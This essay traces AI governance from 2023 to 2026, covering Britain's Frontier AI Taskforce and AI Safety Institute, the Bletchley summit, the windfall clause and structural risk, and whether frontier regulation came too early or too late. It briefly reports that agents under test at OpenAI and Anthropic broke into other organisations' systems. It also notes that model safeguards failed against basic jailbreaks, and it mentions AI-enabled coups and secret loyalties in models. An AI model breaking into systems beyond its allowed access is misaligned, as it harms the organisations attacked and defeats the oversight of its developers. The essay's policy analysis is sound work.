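Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced the white paper and a foundation model taskforce in the same statement to Parliament (*2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*). On 24 April, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* included safety in the plan but dealt mainly with economic growth and public services. The government planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research agency, advised on setting up the taskforce until it had a chair.

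On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a joint statement, published in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they named risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The three executives agreed to work with the Taskforce, but the statement announced no new money or staff. Six days later, they all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI.

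In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety and said the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. He described the £100 million as more than any other government was devoting to AI safety, although seven weeks earlier much of that money had been meant for infrastructure and public services.

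Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018, became the Taskforce's chair on 18 June. The UK government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that safety research would be a key focus in the months before the summit. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and had delegated authority to act quickly. To manage conflicts of interest, he agreed to steps including selling his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them.

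When Hogarth arrived, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Hogarth measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience at the frontier, of which Rajkumar had three. By 7 September, the team had more than 50, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). In his second report, on 30 October, Hogarth (2023) gave a total of 150 and said the research team had tripled in size. This measure overstates the gain a little, since ten people with five years each can't necessarily do what one person with 50 could, but the government clearly had far more expertise than in the spring.

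The 7 September report also announced that the Taskforce's name had changed from "Foundation Model" to "Frontier AI" because its job was now to evaluate risks from the most capable models. By then, the companies had promised "deep model access", and the Taskforce had an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The Taskforce kept part of its earlier purpose. Ministers told Parliament on 19 September that its teams would also develop uses of frontier models in the public sector, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The central risk team promised in the white paper was also in place.

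### Testing before legislating

In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given on 26 October, Sunak explained how the two policies fitted together. He said that only companies were testing their models, that they should not be "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But Britain would not "rush to regulate", partly to encourage innovation and partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, the government would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine new models.

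Researchers such as Carrick Flynn had made much the same case for waiting in 2017. Flynn's colleagues had looked for good policies largely by studying systems that didn't exist, whereas Sunak proposed to use the time to test real ones at the British institute. A government can also change an institute's work much more easily than it can repeal a statute, so a mistake would do less damage. But testing makes people safer only if a company or legislator acts on the results.

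### The Bletchley summit

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Several companies had published their safety policies for the occasion. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak listed four results:

- **A declaration on risks.** It covered harms from bias and misinformation to loss of human control. Every country represented signed it, including China, which some people had not wanted Sunak to invite.
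- **A scientific report.** Bengio would chair a review of the evidence by experts whom the countries nominated. Sunak modelled the idea on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.
- **Cooperation on testing.** A smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release.
- **More summits.** South Korea and France would host the next two.

According to the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), 28 countries signed the declaration recognising the risks, but only 11 joined the agreement on testing.

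On the summit's second day, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, this made it permanent, and Sunak committed to investing in AI safety for the rest of the decade. The institute would test models, including open-source ones, before and after release for risks ranging from bias to loss of control. It got priority access to a £300 million network of computers and agreed to work with the new American institute and Singapore. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed it, as did executives from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

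### Who influenced the policy

People from the field of long-term AI governance had more direct roles in the British government's work than in most other AI policies of 2023. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts, though he was praising a colleague and didn't say which decisions Rajkumar had changed. Jade Leung, who had helped lead the work on *Frontier AI Regulation*, left OpenAI and joined the institute's team in October. By May 2024 she was its chief technology officer. The Taskforce's first partners included the Center for AI Safety, Jeff Alstott's team at RAND, and ARC Evals. Christiano, whose research centre had created ARC Evals, also sat on the Taskforce's board.

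These people probably shaped what the Taskforce tested and how. They are less likely to be the reason Sunak turned it towards safety, since most of them arrived after he had. Rajkumar, who joined in April, is the main exception.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) had regular contact with officials but less visible influence on the result. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), its response to the white paper, mentions an earlier submission and meetings. CLTR asked DSIT to set required standards for foundation models, prepare the ground for frontier regulation, and try out a voluntary scheme in which companies would share information about their models' capabilities and their use of computing power. The government obtained access to models but did not legislate for standards. Even the access is poor evidence that this submission influenced policy, because it refers to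 the government's ambition to lead on AI safety as already announced. Earlier conversations may have mattered more, but the submission doesn't record what anyone said in them.

The timing of the company heads' involvement is clearer. They met Sunak in May, and by 12 June they had promised access. The Taskforce's main purpose changed at about the same time. In October, Sunak quoted the extinction statement and argued that leaders had to take the risks seriously when so many of the biggest developers were warning of them. This is good evidence that the companies' warnings gave him a public justification. But officials had started looking into these risks before the May meeting. GO-Science (2023), the government's science office, had been consulting experts since April for its paper on frontier AI.

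Before the meeting, the government had already decided not to legislate. DSIT had announced the decision in March, and DCMS had favoured light regulation since the previous summer, so the companies benefited from an existing policy. Sunak also had his own reasons. He told London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and he expected leadership on safety to attract jobs and investment.

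### Objections from both directions

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argued that the summit's results were far too weak for the danger its organisers described. The governments had spoken of a turning point for humanity but produced voluntary commitments and "light-touch" institutes. Leslie and colleagues were more troubled that discussions of testing left out questions such as who decides which AI systems companies develop and who benefits from them. An institute that examines models after companies have chosen to build them can't answer these questions, however good its tests are.

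Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed Sunak's main reason for delay. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), he said researchers had already done a great deal of work on how AI functions and on its social and ethical risks. He is right about harms such as biased decisions, which regulators could have addressed with the evidence available in 2023. Sunak's reason is stronger for a rule that would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, because experts had not agreed on how to recognise one. Other scientists welcomed Sunak's caution, including Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath, who called the promise not to rush "comforting" in reactions collected by the Science Media Centre.

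Some groups that supported the summit worried that it would distract from present problems. In *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy of Medical Sciences, 2023), four national academies, including the Royal Society, asked for work on AI's immediate effects on lives and livelihoods as well as on existential risk. The CBI (2023), which represents British businesses, was glad that Sunak would not rush to regulate but wanted "immediate effective governance".

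The government could reply that existing regulators were responsible for present harms and that the institute's remit included bias and misinformation. The Taskforce had also recruited the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to help develop tests of social effects. But the institute's first results, published in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and models' ability to act autonomously. They included no test for bias, so the critics had some reason to doubt that the institute would give equal attention to all the subjects in its remit.

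Access to models also depended on the companies' goodwill. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that a week after Sunak announced the access, it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share. The companies did later cooperate. By May 2024 the institute had tested a frontier model before its release, and later that year it and its American counterpart examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But this doesn't show what a company would do if a test threatened a profitable launch. It could withhold its next model, and the institute would have no legal power to demand it.

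*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) made a broader case for the British approach. Leicht considered safety institutes the main success of the period because they built expertise and credibility without provoking the opposition that binding rules did. He argued that when the dangers became more concrete, governments would listen to an institution they already trusted. He acknowledged that his preference for later advocacy is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller incidents as a warning. His argument also does little to answer Leslie and colleagues' objection, since an institute may face little opposition partly because it does not challenge the companies' power.

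### The institute after Bletchley

By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco. In April it had tested several publicly available models. Some could provide knowledge useful for both good and harmful purposes, but the models struggled in other areas. Their safeguards failed against even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. The institute also released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use. In May, Bengio's group published an interim version of the scientific report with experts from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations.

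According to Leicht, the Labour government that replaced Sunak's in July 2024 mostly kept his commitments on safety. On 14 February 2025 the institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute. The new name suited its first published tests, which focused on misuse and on models acting on their own, better than it suited the broad remit of 2023.

Britain still had no frontier AI bill in 2026, so its institute lacked the powers over developers that the EU's AI Office gained that August. Sunak had justified waiting on the grounds that the government first needed to understand the technology. The institute's 2024 results on safeguards were already the kind of evidence he wanted. Parliament could at least have given the institute a legal right to examine models before release, without first deciding how safe a model must be.

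## Which earlier themes lost attention

By the end of 2023, officials in Washington, Brussels and London were worried about much the same dangers, chiefly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Dafoe's research agenda of August 2018 had also covered who would get the money from advanced AI, how countries could avoid racing for it, and what sort of world people should try to build with it. Some of these subjects faded during the turn to regulation, while others had never received much attention.

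### Three maps of the field

Dafoe divided the field into three parts. "Technical landscape" covers what AI might become able to do, how soon, and how hard it would be to make safe. "AI politics" covers how governments, companies and the public will compete over AI, and "ideal governance" covers what they would build if they could cooperate. He compared the work to planning a new city, which requires knowing the price and strength of steel, understanding the quarrels between developers and residents, and having a master plan.

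None of the three parts was about drafting rules, but slides from a talk by Dafoe, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) posted online, add a fourth, "Policy", for turning long-term goals into near-term action.

The June 2023 post *A summary of current work in AI governance* sorts the work into strategy, industry, government and field-building. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, November 2023) covers the problem first, then the options, and then concrete proposals.

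| Theme | Dafoe, August 2018 | Summary of current work, June 2023 | Maas, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI's profits | Part of a section on inequality and jobs | No heading | One item in a list of things companies could do together |
| Harm from incentives | A related risk in the introduction | A threat, but not a line of work | One of several ways to classify risks |
| Racing among states | Two sections | A threat, and a heading for international governance | Models of races, and many proposals for treaties and institutions |
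| Cooperation between AI systems | No heading | A threat with "little public writing" | One disaster scenario |
| What society to aim for | One of the three parts, in 4 pages | No heading | Three bullet points |
| Testing models | A heading on measuring capabilities | Its own heading, as a "comparatively new area" | Among the things developers can do |

These overviews can't measure effort directly. Dafoe listed questions he thought people should study, whereas the June 2023 post describes the work that one fairly new researcher found under way. Maas listed publications, including old ones, so a 2019 proposal could appear in his review even if nobody was still working on it. He deliberately included a wide range of work, but guessed that on many questions he had still found at most about 70% of it.

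A subject can also attract a smaller share of researchers while the number working on it grows. If 6 of 60 researchers study it, and later 10 of 200 do, its share has fallen from 10% to 5%.

The comparison suggests that profit-sharing and harm from incentives lost prominence relative to testing and legislation. Discussion of racing among states changed form more than it declined. The ideal society and cooperation between AI systems are better described as subjects that failed to grow. Dafoe called ideal governance the "least developed" of his agenda's three parts and gave it 4 of their 37 pages.

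Maas's *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022) sorted strategic thinking into 15 approaches, the last a placeholder for any he had missed. Only the "Anticipatory" approach involved immediately adopting rules explicitly tailored to future transformative AI. Another approach was a joint international project to prevent a race and share the benefits, and a third called for fundamental changes in the world before anything else. The frontier AI proposals of 2023 were closest to the "Anticipatory" approach.

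### Sharing the profits

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies commit themselves early to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The money would help people who lost their jobs to automation, for example, and spread the gains beyond shareholders. The rates rise in steps, as with income tax, but the steps depend on the company's profit as a share of the whole world's output. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion:

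| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Rate | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Not reached |

The company gives away $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign early, when none yet had a serious prospect of such profits and the promise was therefore cheap. They estimated an expected cost of $649 million in present value for a company that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of reaching this level and would then owe the same sum every year. That was about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. (The 10% annual discount rate they reported actually gives about $1 billion.) On their figures,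 a company with a 20% chance would face an expected cost of nearly $13 billion, so shareholders have less reason to agree as their company's prospects improve.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American directors' duty to act in the company's interest need not rule out such a gift, because courts judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for running a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but nobody knew then what the options would be worth.

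O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxing the profits might be better overall than the windfall clause, but the clause required only the consent of individual companies, whereas a large tax reform needs a political majority. The clause could also send money abroad, which most taxes don't do. They worried more about companies using accounting tricks to avoid paying than about the argument for taxation, and thought careful drafting could only partly prevent such tricks.

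### Harm without a culprit

People usually divide the risks of AI into misuse, where someone intends harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't want. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third category, structural risks, which come from the way a technology changes people's incentives. GovAI's summary of the article mentions that AI might destabilise nuclear deterrence.

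If AI makes it much easier to find a country's hidden missiles, that country can no longer be sure the missiles would survive an attack, so it has more reason to fire first in a crisis. War becomes more likely even though the detection system works as intended and its users may only want to defend themselves.

Maas gives the example of railways, which allegedly contributed to the outbreak of the First World War. Armies that moved by rail depended on fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation schedules, which made it hard for a government to prepare for war without starting one. The trains did not malfunction, and moving troops was a normal use for them.

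The category has no sharp boundary, since most disasters involve some mix of bad intentions, mistakes and bad incentives. If a company skips safety tests because its rival is about to release a model, and its own model then fails, the failure is an accident, but the rivalry is part of the cause. The distinction is still useful because different causes call for different remedies. Better tests might have caught the fault, but they would not remove the pressure to skip testing.

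This idea received little attention in the frontier proposals of 2023. Anderljung and colleagues defined severe risks as harm through misuse or accident, the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had found insufficient. A regulator could test every model in the missile example and find no faults.

### Races and cooperation

Dafoe's agenda treats a race as a situation in which being ahead is so valuable that competitors sacrifice other things, including caution. He wanted to know whether races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, and whether a leading group could safely stay ahead by closing off its research.

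He also set out four kinds of international body that might prevent a race or end one:

- an agency that sets safety standards
- one that also checks compliance, and authorises countries to impose sanctions on violators
- one strong enough to enforce the rules itself
- one that has a monopoly on developing the dangerous technology.

Dafoe thought AI less suited to such agreements than other technologies because compliance would be hard to define and verify, and a country that cheated might quickly gain a decisive advantage. In AI's favour, he mentioned that China and the West had a relatively cooperative relationship by the standards of earlier arms races. That became less true by October 2022, when the United States imposed chip controls on China in an effort to win the race, or at least not lose it.

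Research on cooperation between AI systems concerns failures that can occur even when each system does what its owner wanted. If two companies let AI agents negotiate a contract, and each agent has learned that refusing to compromise usually wins better terms, both may refuse until the deal collapses. The same failure between agents acting for armed forces could be catastrophic. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe and colleagues, was the main early statement of the research programme. Testing one model at a time, as was usual in 2023, would miss the problem because it arises between systems.

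### What to aim for

In the ideal governance part of his agenda, Dafoe asks which values people around the world share, which institutions could protect those values, and how to describe a good outcome attractively enough that rivals would rather cooperate than fight over their shares.

The hardest conflict Dafoe described was between security and freedom. Preventing anyone from building a catastrophic AI system might require central control of development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down. But whoever held such powers could use them to rule permanently. Dafoe wanted institutions that could resist both a dictator and an oppressive majority, and suggested recruiting political scientists who studied constitutions instead of redoing their work.

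This had some bearing on practical politics. Dafoe argued that people may find it easier to agree on sharing wealth before they know who will have it, which is also the logic of the windfall clause. He wanted to build such principles into institutions early, while the stakes were low.

### Why these themes receded

These themes may have lost attention because nobody in government was asking for such work. That would help explain the loss of interest in ideal governance, since an official drafting a bill has little use for a study of humanity's common values. It explains profit-sharing less well, because the windfall clause needed companies to sign it, not officials. Companies made public promises at the White House in July 2023, but profit-sharing was not among them. The clause would have cost them nothing that year, but the White House would have had no results to point to for years.

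Another explanation is that these themes produced no rule for the near future. This is the best explanation for the neglect of structural risk, since a legislator can require a company to test its model but can't require two countries to trust each other. The explanation fails for the windfall clause, though, which had rates and a worked example when most of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas of 2023 still lacked details.

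The people who developed these themes also took other jobs. O'Keefe and his *Windfall Clause* co-author Jade Leung went to OpenAI, Dafoe to DeepMind and Zwetsloot to Horizon. The field was small enough that losing four people mattered. But O'Keefe was already using an OpenAI email address when *The Windfall Clause* appeared, so working for a company didn't stop him from writing about its profits. The departures also don't explain why newcomers didn't take up the subject.

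Some of the work continued under other names. *Democratising AI* (2023) discusses the windfall clause as a way to "democratise" AI's profits, and how to compensate people whose writing and art were used to train the models. Concern about racing continued in Muehlhauser's proposal to let competitors cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, and later in Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause.

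After GPT-4, researchers who expected advanced AI sooner could also have dropped subjects such as inequality and redistribution without deciding that they were unimportant. Dafoe's agenda places these subjects under domestic politics, and he wrote that domestic political questions matter less if AI with the full range of human abilities arrives within about ten years. Maas similarly wrote in 2022 that extremely short timelines would move him towards the "Anticipatory" approach, provided there was a reasonably good chance of making AI safe.

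The five themes lost attention for different reasons. The main one was the lack of a usable rule, since even a researcher who stayed in the field and cared about structural risk had little to offer an official in 2023. Research on AI races lost attention in large part because it was relabelled. Ideal governance had little attention to lose, since few people were working on it to begin with.

### What carried over

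Several older ideas became more prominent because they were easy to turn into rules. One was the search for ways developers could make claims about their systems that outsiders could verify. Dafoe had asked in 2018 whether inspectors could confirm that a company was following a safety policy without learning its technical secrets. Shavit's inspection scheme for chips and the proposals for outside audits were attempts to answer that question.

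Norms about publishing research and releasing models also survived. *A summary of current work in AI governance* counts them as a partial success because OpenAI withheld many technical details of GPT-4 and DeepMind had reduced its major releases. This is generous, since a company hiding its methods from competitors would do the same. Whistleblower protection has a clearer history. Dafoe's agenda includes it in a short list, the June 2023 post names it among areas where its author wanted to see more work, and California law has included it since 2025.

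### What came back

Structural risk never disappeared completely as a topic. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, takes most of its points, with acknowledgement, from Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) examined the structural risks of bringing AI rapidly into many industries, and its title repeats the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had tried to move beyond in their 2019 article.

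A broader revival followed in 2025. That January, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers, and that need would weaken as AI replaced people. Dafoe had named a similar danger in 2018, "value erosion from competition", in which everyone gives up more and more of what they care about to keep up. The June 2023 post also lists gradual loss of control through automation as a threat, so the worry was familiar even when few people were working on it.

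In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, on how a small group could use AI to take over a country. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey, and AI could replace them. Dafoe had made the same point about autonomous weapons, which could let a ruler repress people without military officers' consent. In 2023 work on the subject had given auditors nothing to look for, but the 2025 report adds measures that a company or government could adopt, such as auditing models for secret loyalties to particular people.

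The later writers may have reached the same worries by watching AI improve, so these similarities don't prove that they set out to revive Dafoe's agenda. The link is more explicit for profit-sharing, where the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with distributing AI's economic gains, has taken up the old name as well as the subject. It would be harder to persuade companies to adopt a voluntary clause now than in 2019, because its expected cost was low only while enormous profits seemed very unlikely.

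## Was the turn premature, overdue or mis-aimed?

By the end of 2024, people who wanted AI regulation were arguing about how badly they had handled 2023. Some thought they had moved too early, while others thought they had wasted the years before ChatGPT. Critics had said from the start that the new rules targeted the wrong thing.

### Too early

Leicht argued in December 2024, two months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, that the turn to frontier AI regulation came too early. He said that a rule against a danger that doesn't exist yet imposes burdens now but brings its benefits later. Companies have to file reports this year and voters hear about another regulation, but nobody's life gets noticeably better.

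To win support for such a rule, advocates have to describe the danger vividly. Leicht accepted that policy groups usually hedged with care, but he thought the hedges got lost in short meetings and news reports. If the disaster then doesn't happen, officials are less likely to believe the next warning. His example was the risk of AI-assisted pathogens, which some decision-makers came to see as more urgent than the evidence justified. Advocates who had relied on this risk lost credibility when later studies suggested that it was currently limited.

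Early advocacy also created opponents and brought awkward allies. Academics who favoured open-source models, and companies outside the leading group, largely kept opposing SB 1047 after its supporters made concessions. Leicht expected them to regroup faster next time. The bill's backers included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which opponents could portray as just wanting less AI. In Europe, safety advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but they ended up defending all of it when the whole Act was in danger.

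Leicht thought a better moment would come, because AI would probably do moderate harm before very large harm. He admitted that this assumes risks grow without sudden jumps. In his view, advocates had moved too early only if they were trying to build a strong position for later debates. If they believed 2023 was their only chance to get the necessary rules, they should, if anything, have pushed harder.

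Jason Green-Lowe, who had run the Center for AI Policy, disagreed in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts from 2025. He argued that the opposition had been there all along and becomes visible only when somebody introduces a bill. By his count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, so they were going to notice any bill. He also thought that years of warnings without a single bill would have looked insincere. His argument is good for the large companies but weaker for the academics and start-ups, who had no such staff and may never have organised without SB 1047 to oppose.

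Leicht's later writing raises more problems for his verdict. After Vice President Vance disavowed the emphasis on safety at the Paris summit in February 2025, Leicht explained in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* why the methods of 2023 had stopped working. In 2023 politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and wanted experts to explain it, so an expert could add a cautious message to the explanation. Two years later they believed they understood it, and an aide could look up which side any expert had taken on SB 1047. If so, advocates could not have preserved the opportunity by keeping quiet, because somebody else would have made the first impression. Leicht also warned against counting on a disaster to change minds, since there may never be one, or the first may be a catastrophe.

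Something like Leicht's better moment arrived in 2026, with warnings short of catastrophe, as he had predicted. That spring, Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws alarmed officials. In the summer, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic turned out to have broken into other organisations' systems. Members of Congress introduced bills both before and after the break-ins became known.

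The evidence that early advocacy hurt later chances for regulation is weak. President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order, asked companies for access to their models before release and signed an accord on outside audits. Both measures are voluntary, and perhaps a law would have been passed by then if the subject had been less politicised. But the general mood against technology regulation, which Leicht also mentions, would explain the lack of a law equally well. The European Commission could formally question OpenAI and Anthropic because legislators had passed binding rules for large models during the period that Leicht considered too early.

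Even the pathogen warning looks less like a false alarm than it did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement in April 2025, less than five months after Leicht's article, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. However, that was OpenAI's interpretation of its own tests, and it doesn't prove that a novice could succeed.

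Leicht's verdict would be wrong if a catastrophe came without a smaller warning first. It would be harder to defend if Congress passed binding rules on the advice of the people who had been warning it since 2023, because their credibility would then have survived. Neither had happened by December 2026.

### Too late

The opposite complaint is that the turn came too late, because institutions take years to build. More than five years passed between the first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, and when the Commission could enforce the duties on large models. On this view, people who wait until they know which rule is best will get it years after they need it.

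Green-Lowe added that advocates learn by advocating. Writing papers doesn't teach them what they need to know, such as which senator cares about whistleblowers and which staff member will return a call. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and called the ratio backwards. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a later post with the same message, puts the ratio at about 3.6 to one. Both figures come from people who want more advocacy, and both depend on how one counts people who write reports and also brief officials about them.

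We also can't infer from the ratio what more advocates would have achieved. By their own account, the Center for AI Policy's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in about two years and got their edits into three draft bills. Their licensing bill did not become law, and the centre ran out of money in 2025. Green-Lowe blamed funders who were mostly academic researchers and, in his view, undervalued political work. A former colleague thought the centre had also hired too quickly. Getting edits into three draft bills may be a decent result for a small team, or it may show that Congress wasn't going to act no matter who asked.

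Green-Lowe thought a new field needs a period of abstract research before it lobbies for particular laws, much as Gregor Mendel would have been in no position to demand specific laws on biodiversity. He complained that AI governance had finished this stage but kept doing abstract research. Whether the turn of 2023 was overdue depends on what policies anyone could have got adopted in 2021.

The best opportunity was in Brussels, where legislators were already considering a bill, but the Council's draft did not cover general-purpose AI until May 2022. If more people had argued for covering it in 2021, that might have happened sooner. In London, the government had already promised to assess long-term risks, yet the responsible department was still hiring its first frontier AI researcher in April 2023. Advocates could have asked for ten such researchers without knowing whether any particular law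 would do good or harm.

A duty to report large training runs might have been possible too, and it would have continued to work tolerably well. Suppose a legislature in 2021 had set the threshold at 10^24 operations, about three times what GPT-3 took. The rule would have covered GPT-4, which took twenty times that amount by an outside estimate. It would also have covered DeepSeek's V3, which took more than three times that amount but fell below both the American and the European thresholds of 2023. By 2025 the rule would also have covered dozens of models that nobody worried about, but that does little harm if their developers only have to send in a form.

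Stronger measures, such as licences or compulsory safety tests, were out of reach. In 2021 there was no agreed definition of a frontier model, there were almost no tests for dangerous capabilities, and there was little sign that ministers wanted either. As late as July 2022, the British government was telling regulators to concentrate on high risks instead of "hypothetical" ones. So the complaint is fair about staff, monitoring and the EU's draft, but not about these stronger measures.

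Even the fair part of the claim that the turn was overdue would be weaker if records showed that officials had turned down the modest requests before ChatGPT, since officials would then be responsible for the delay. It would also be weaker if an early rule had done lasting damage. The AI Act's first draft is the closest example, because it left out large models, but Parliament and the Council were able to amend it before it became law.

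### Rules that produce evidence

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of what California should do instead. The resulting report, by Bommasani and colleagues, takes a position between acting early and waiting. It borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from the international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chaired. The dilemma is that governments may adopt useless measures if they act on weak evidence, but may be unprepared if they wait, especially if AI's abilities jump.

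Bommasani and colleagues proposed to start with rules that produce information:

- Developers publish how they obtain data, secure their models and test them before release.
- Outside researchers get legal protection when they examine a model for flaws.
- Employees can report dangers without losing their jobs.
- Somebody collects reports of harm once a model is in use, and regulators check whether their existing powers are enough to deal with it.

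Legislators can then tighten or drop rules according to what they learn. The report does not endorse any particular bill.

Bommasani and colleagues argue against simply waiting because evidence may not accumulate by itself. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research for years, and the oil industry's internal documents acknowledged climate risks. They don't accuse AI companies of the same motives, but a company that holds all the test results controls what everybody else can learn from them. They also reject the idea that governments may respond only to harm that has already happened, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

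The report drew on people from different sides of the quarrels of 2023. Deborah Raji, who had feared that legislators would neglect bias and privacy, was in the writing and editing group. Reviewers of the draft included Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Arvind Narayanan, who had warned against letting a handful of companies control the best models. Reviewing the draft did not mean endorsing it, but this group would probably have been less friendly to a plan for licences.

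Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, so California is now trying a version of the idea. Europe's first incident reports have already shown that companies don't always know what their own agents are doing, which is one weakness of the approach. Publishing information also doesn't stop a dangerous release unless someone has the power and courage to act on it. The approach will have failed if years of reports lead to no change in the rules, or if no serious evidence of danger emerges before a disaster.

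### Away from present harms

Within days of the pause letter of March 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their two co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, argued that the letter focused on an imaginary future and left out harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, likewise wanted legislators to focus on the power that a few technology companies already had. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public judges risk, reports that the editors of *Nature* urged people in June 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

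The argument assumes that talk of extinction has certain effects, such as attracting investment to AI or making technology executives more prominent, and that those effects take attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the first assumption, on the grounds that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and for much of the worry. The paper accepts that executives could distract legislators by promoting self-regulation while resisting regulation, or by talking only about hypothetical systems and playing down the harm from existing ones.

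Talk of existential risk could also distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news items in the style of the New York Times. One group read about threats to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's possible harms and benefits. The researchers asked them what AI could cause in Study 1, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter in Study 2, and all three questions in Study 3.

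The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed people's ratings. A dagger marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the many hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28† | not asked | +0.25† |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18† | not asked | +0.12 |
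| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If people had a fixed amount of worry, the figures in the lower three rows should be negative. Only one is, the drop of 0.42 in Study 2. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. People in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

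This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. But participants read a few headlines once, after a year in which most had probably seen many like them. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with one bill and a small staff has to choose which to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and institutions' agendas. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

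The evidence from governments is mixed on whether attention to frontier AI crowded out work on problems such as discrimination. Biden's order both strengthened protections against discrimination and introduced reports on the largest models, but the British institute's first published tests left out bias. If the agencies that enforce discrimination and privacy law kept their staff and caseload while spending on frontier AI grew, the complaint about crowding out would be wrong, at least for institutions. Checking this would be more informative than another survey, but nobody seems to have done it carefully.

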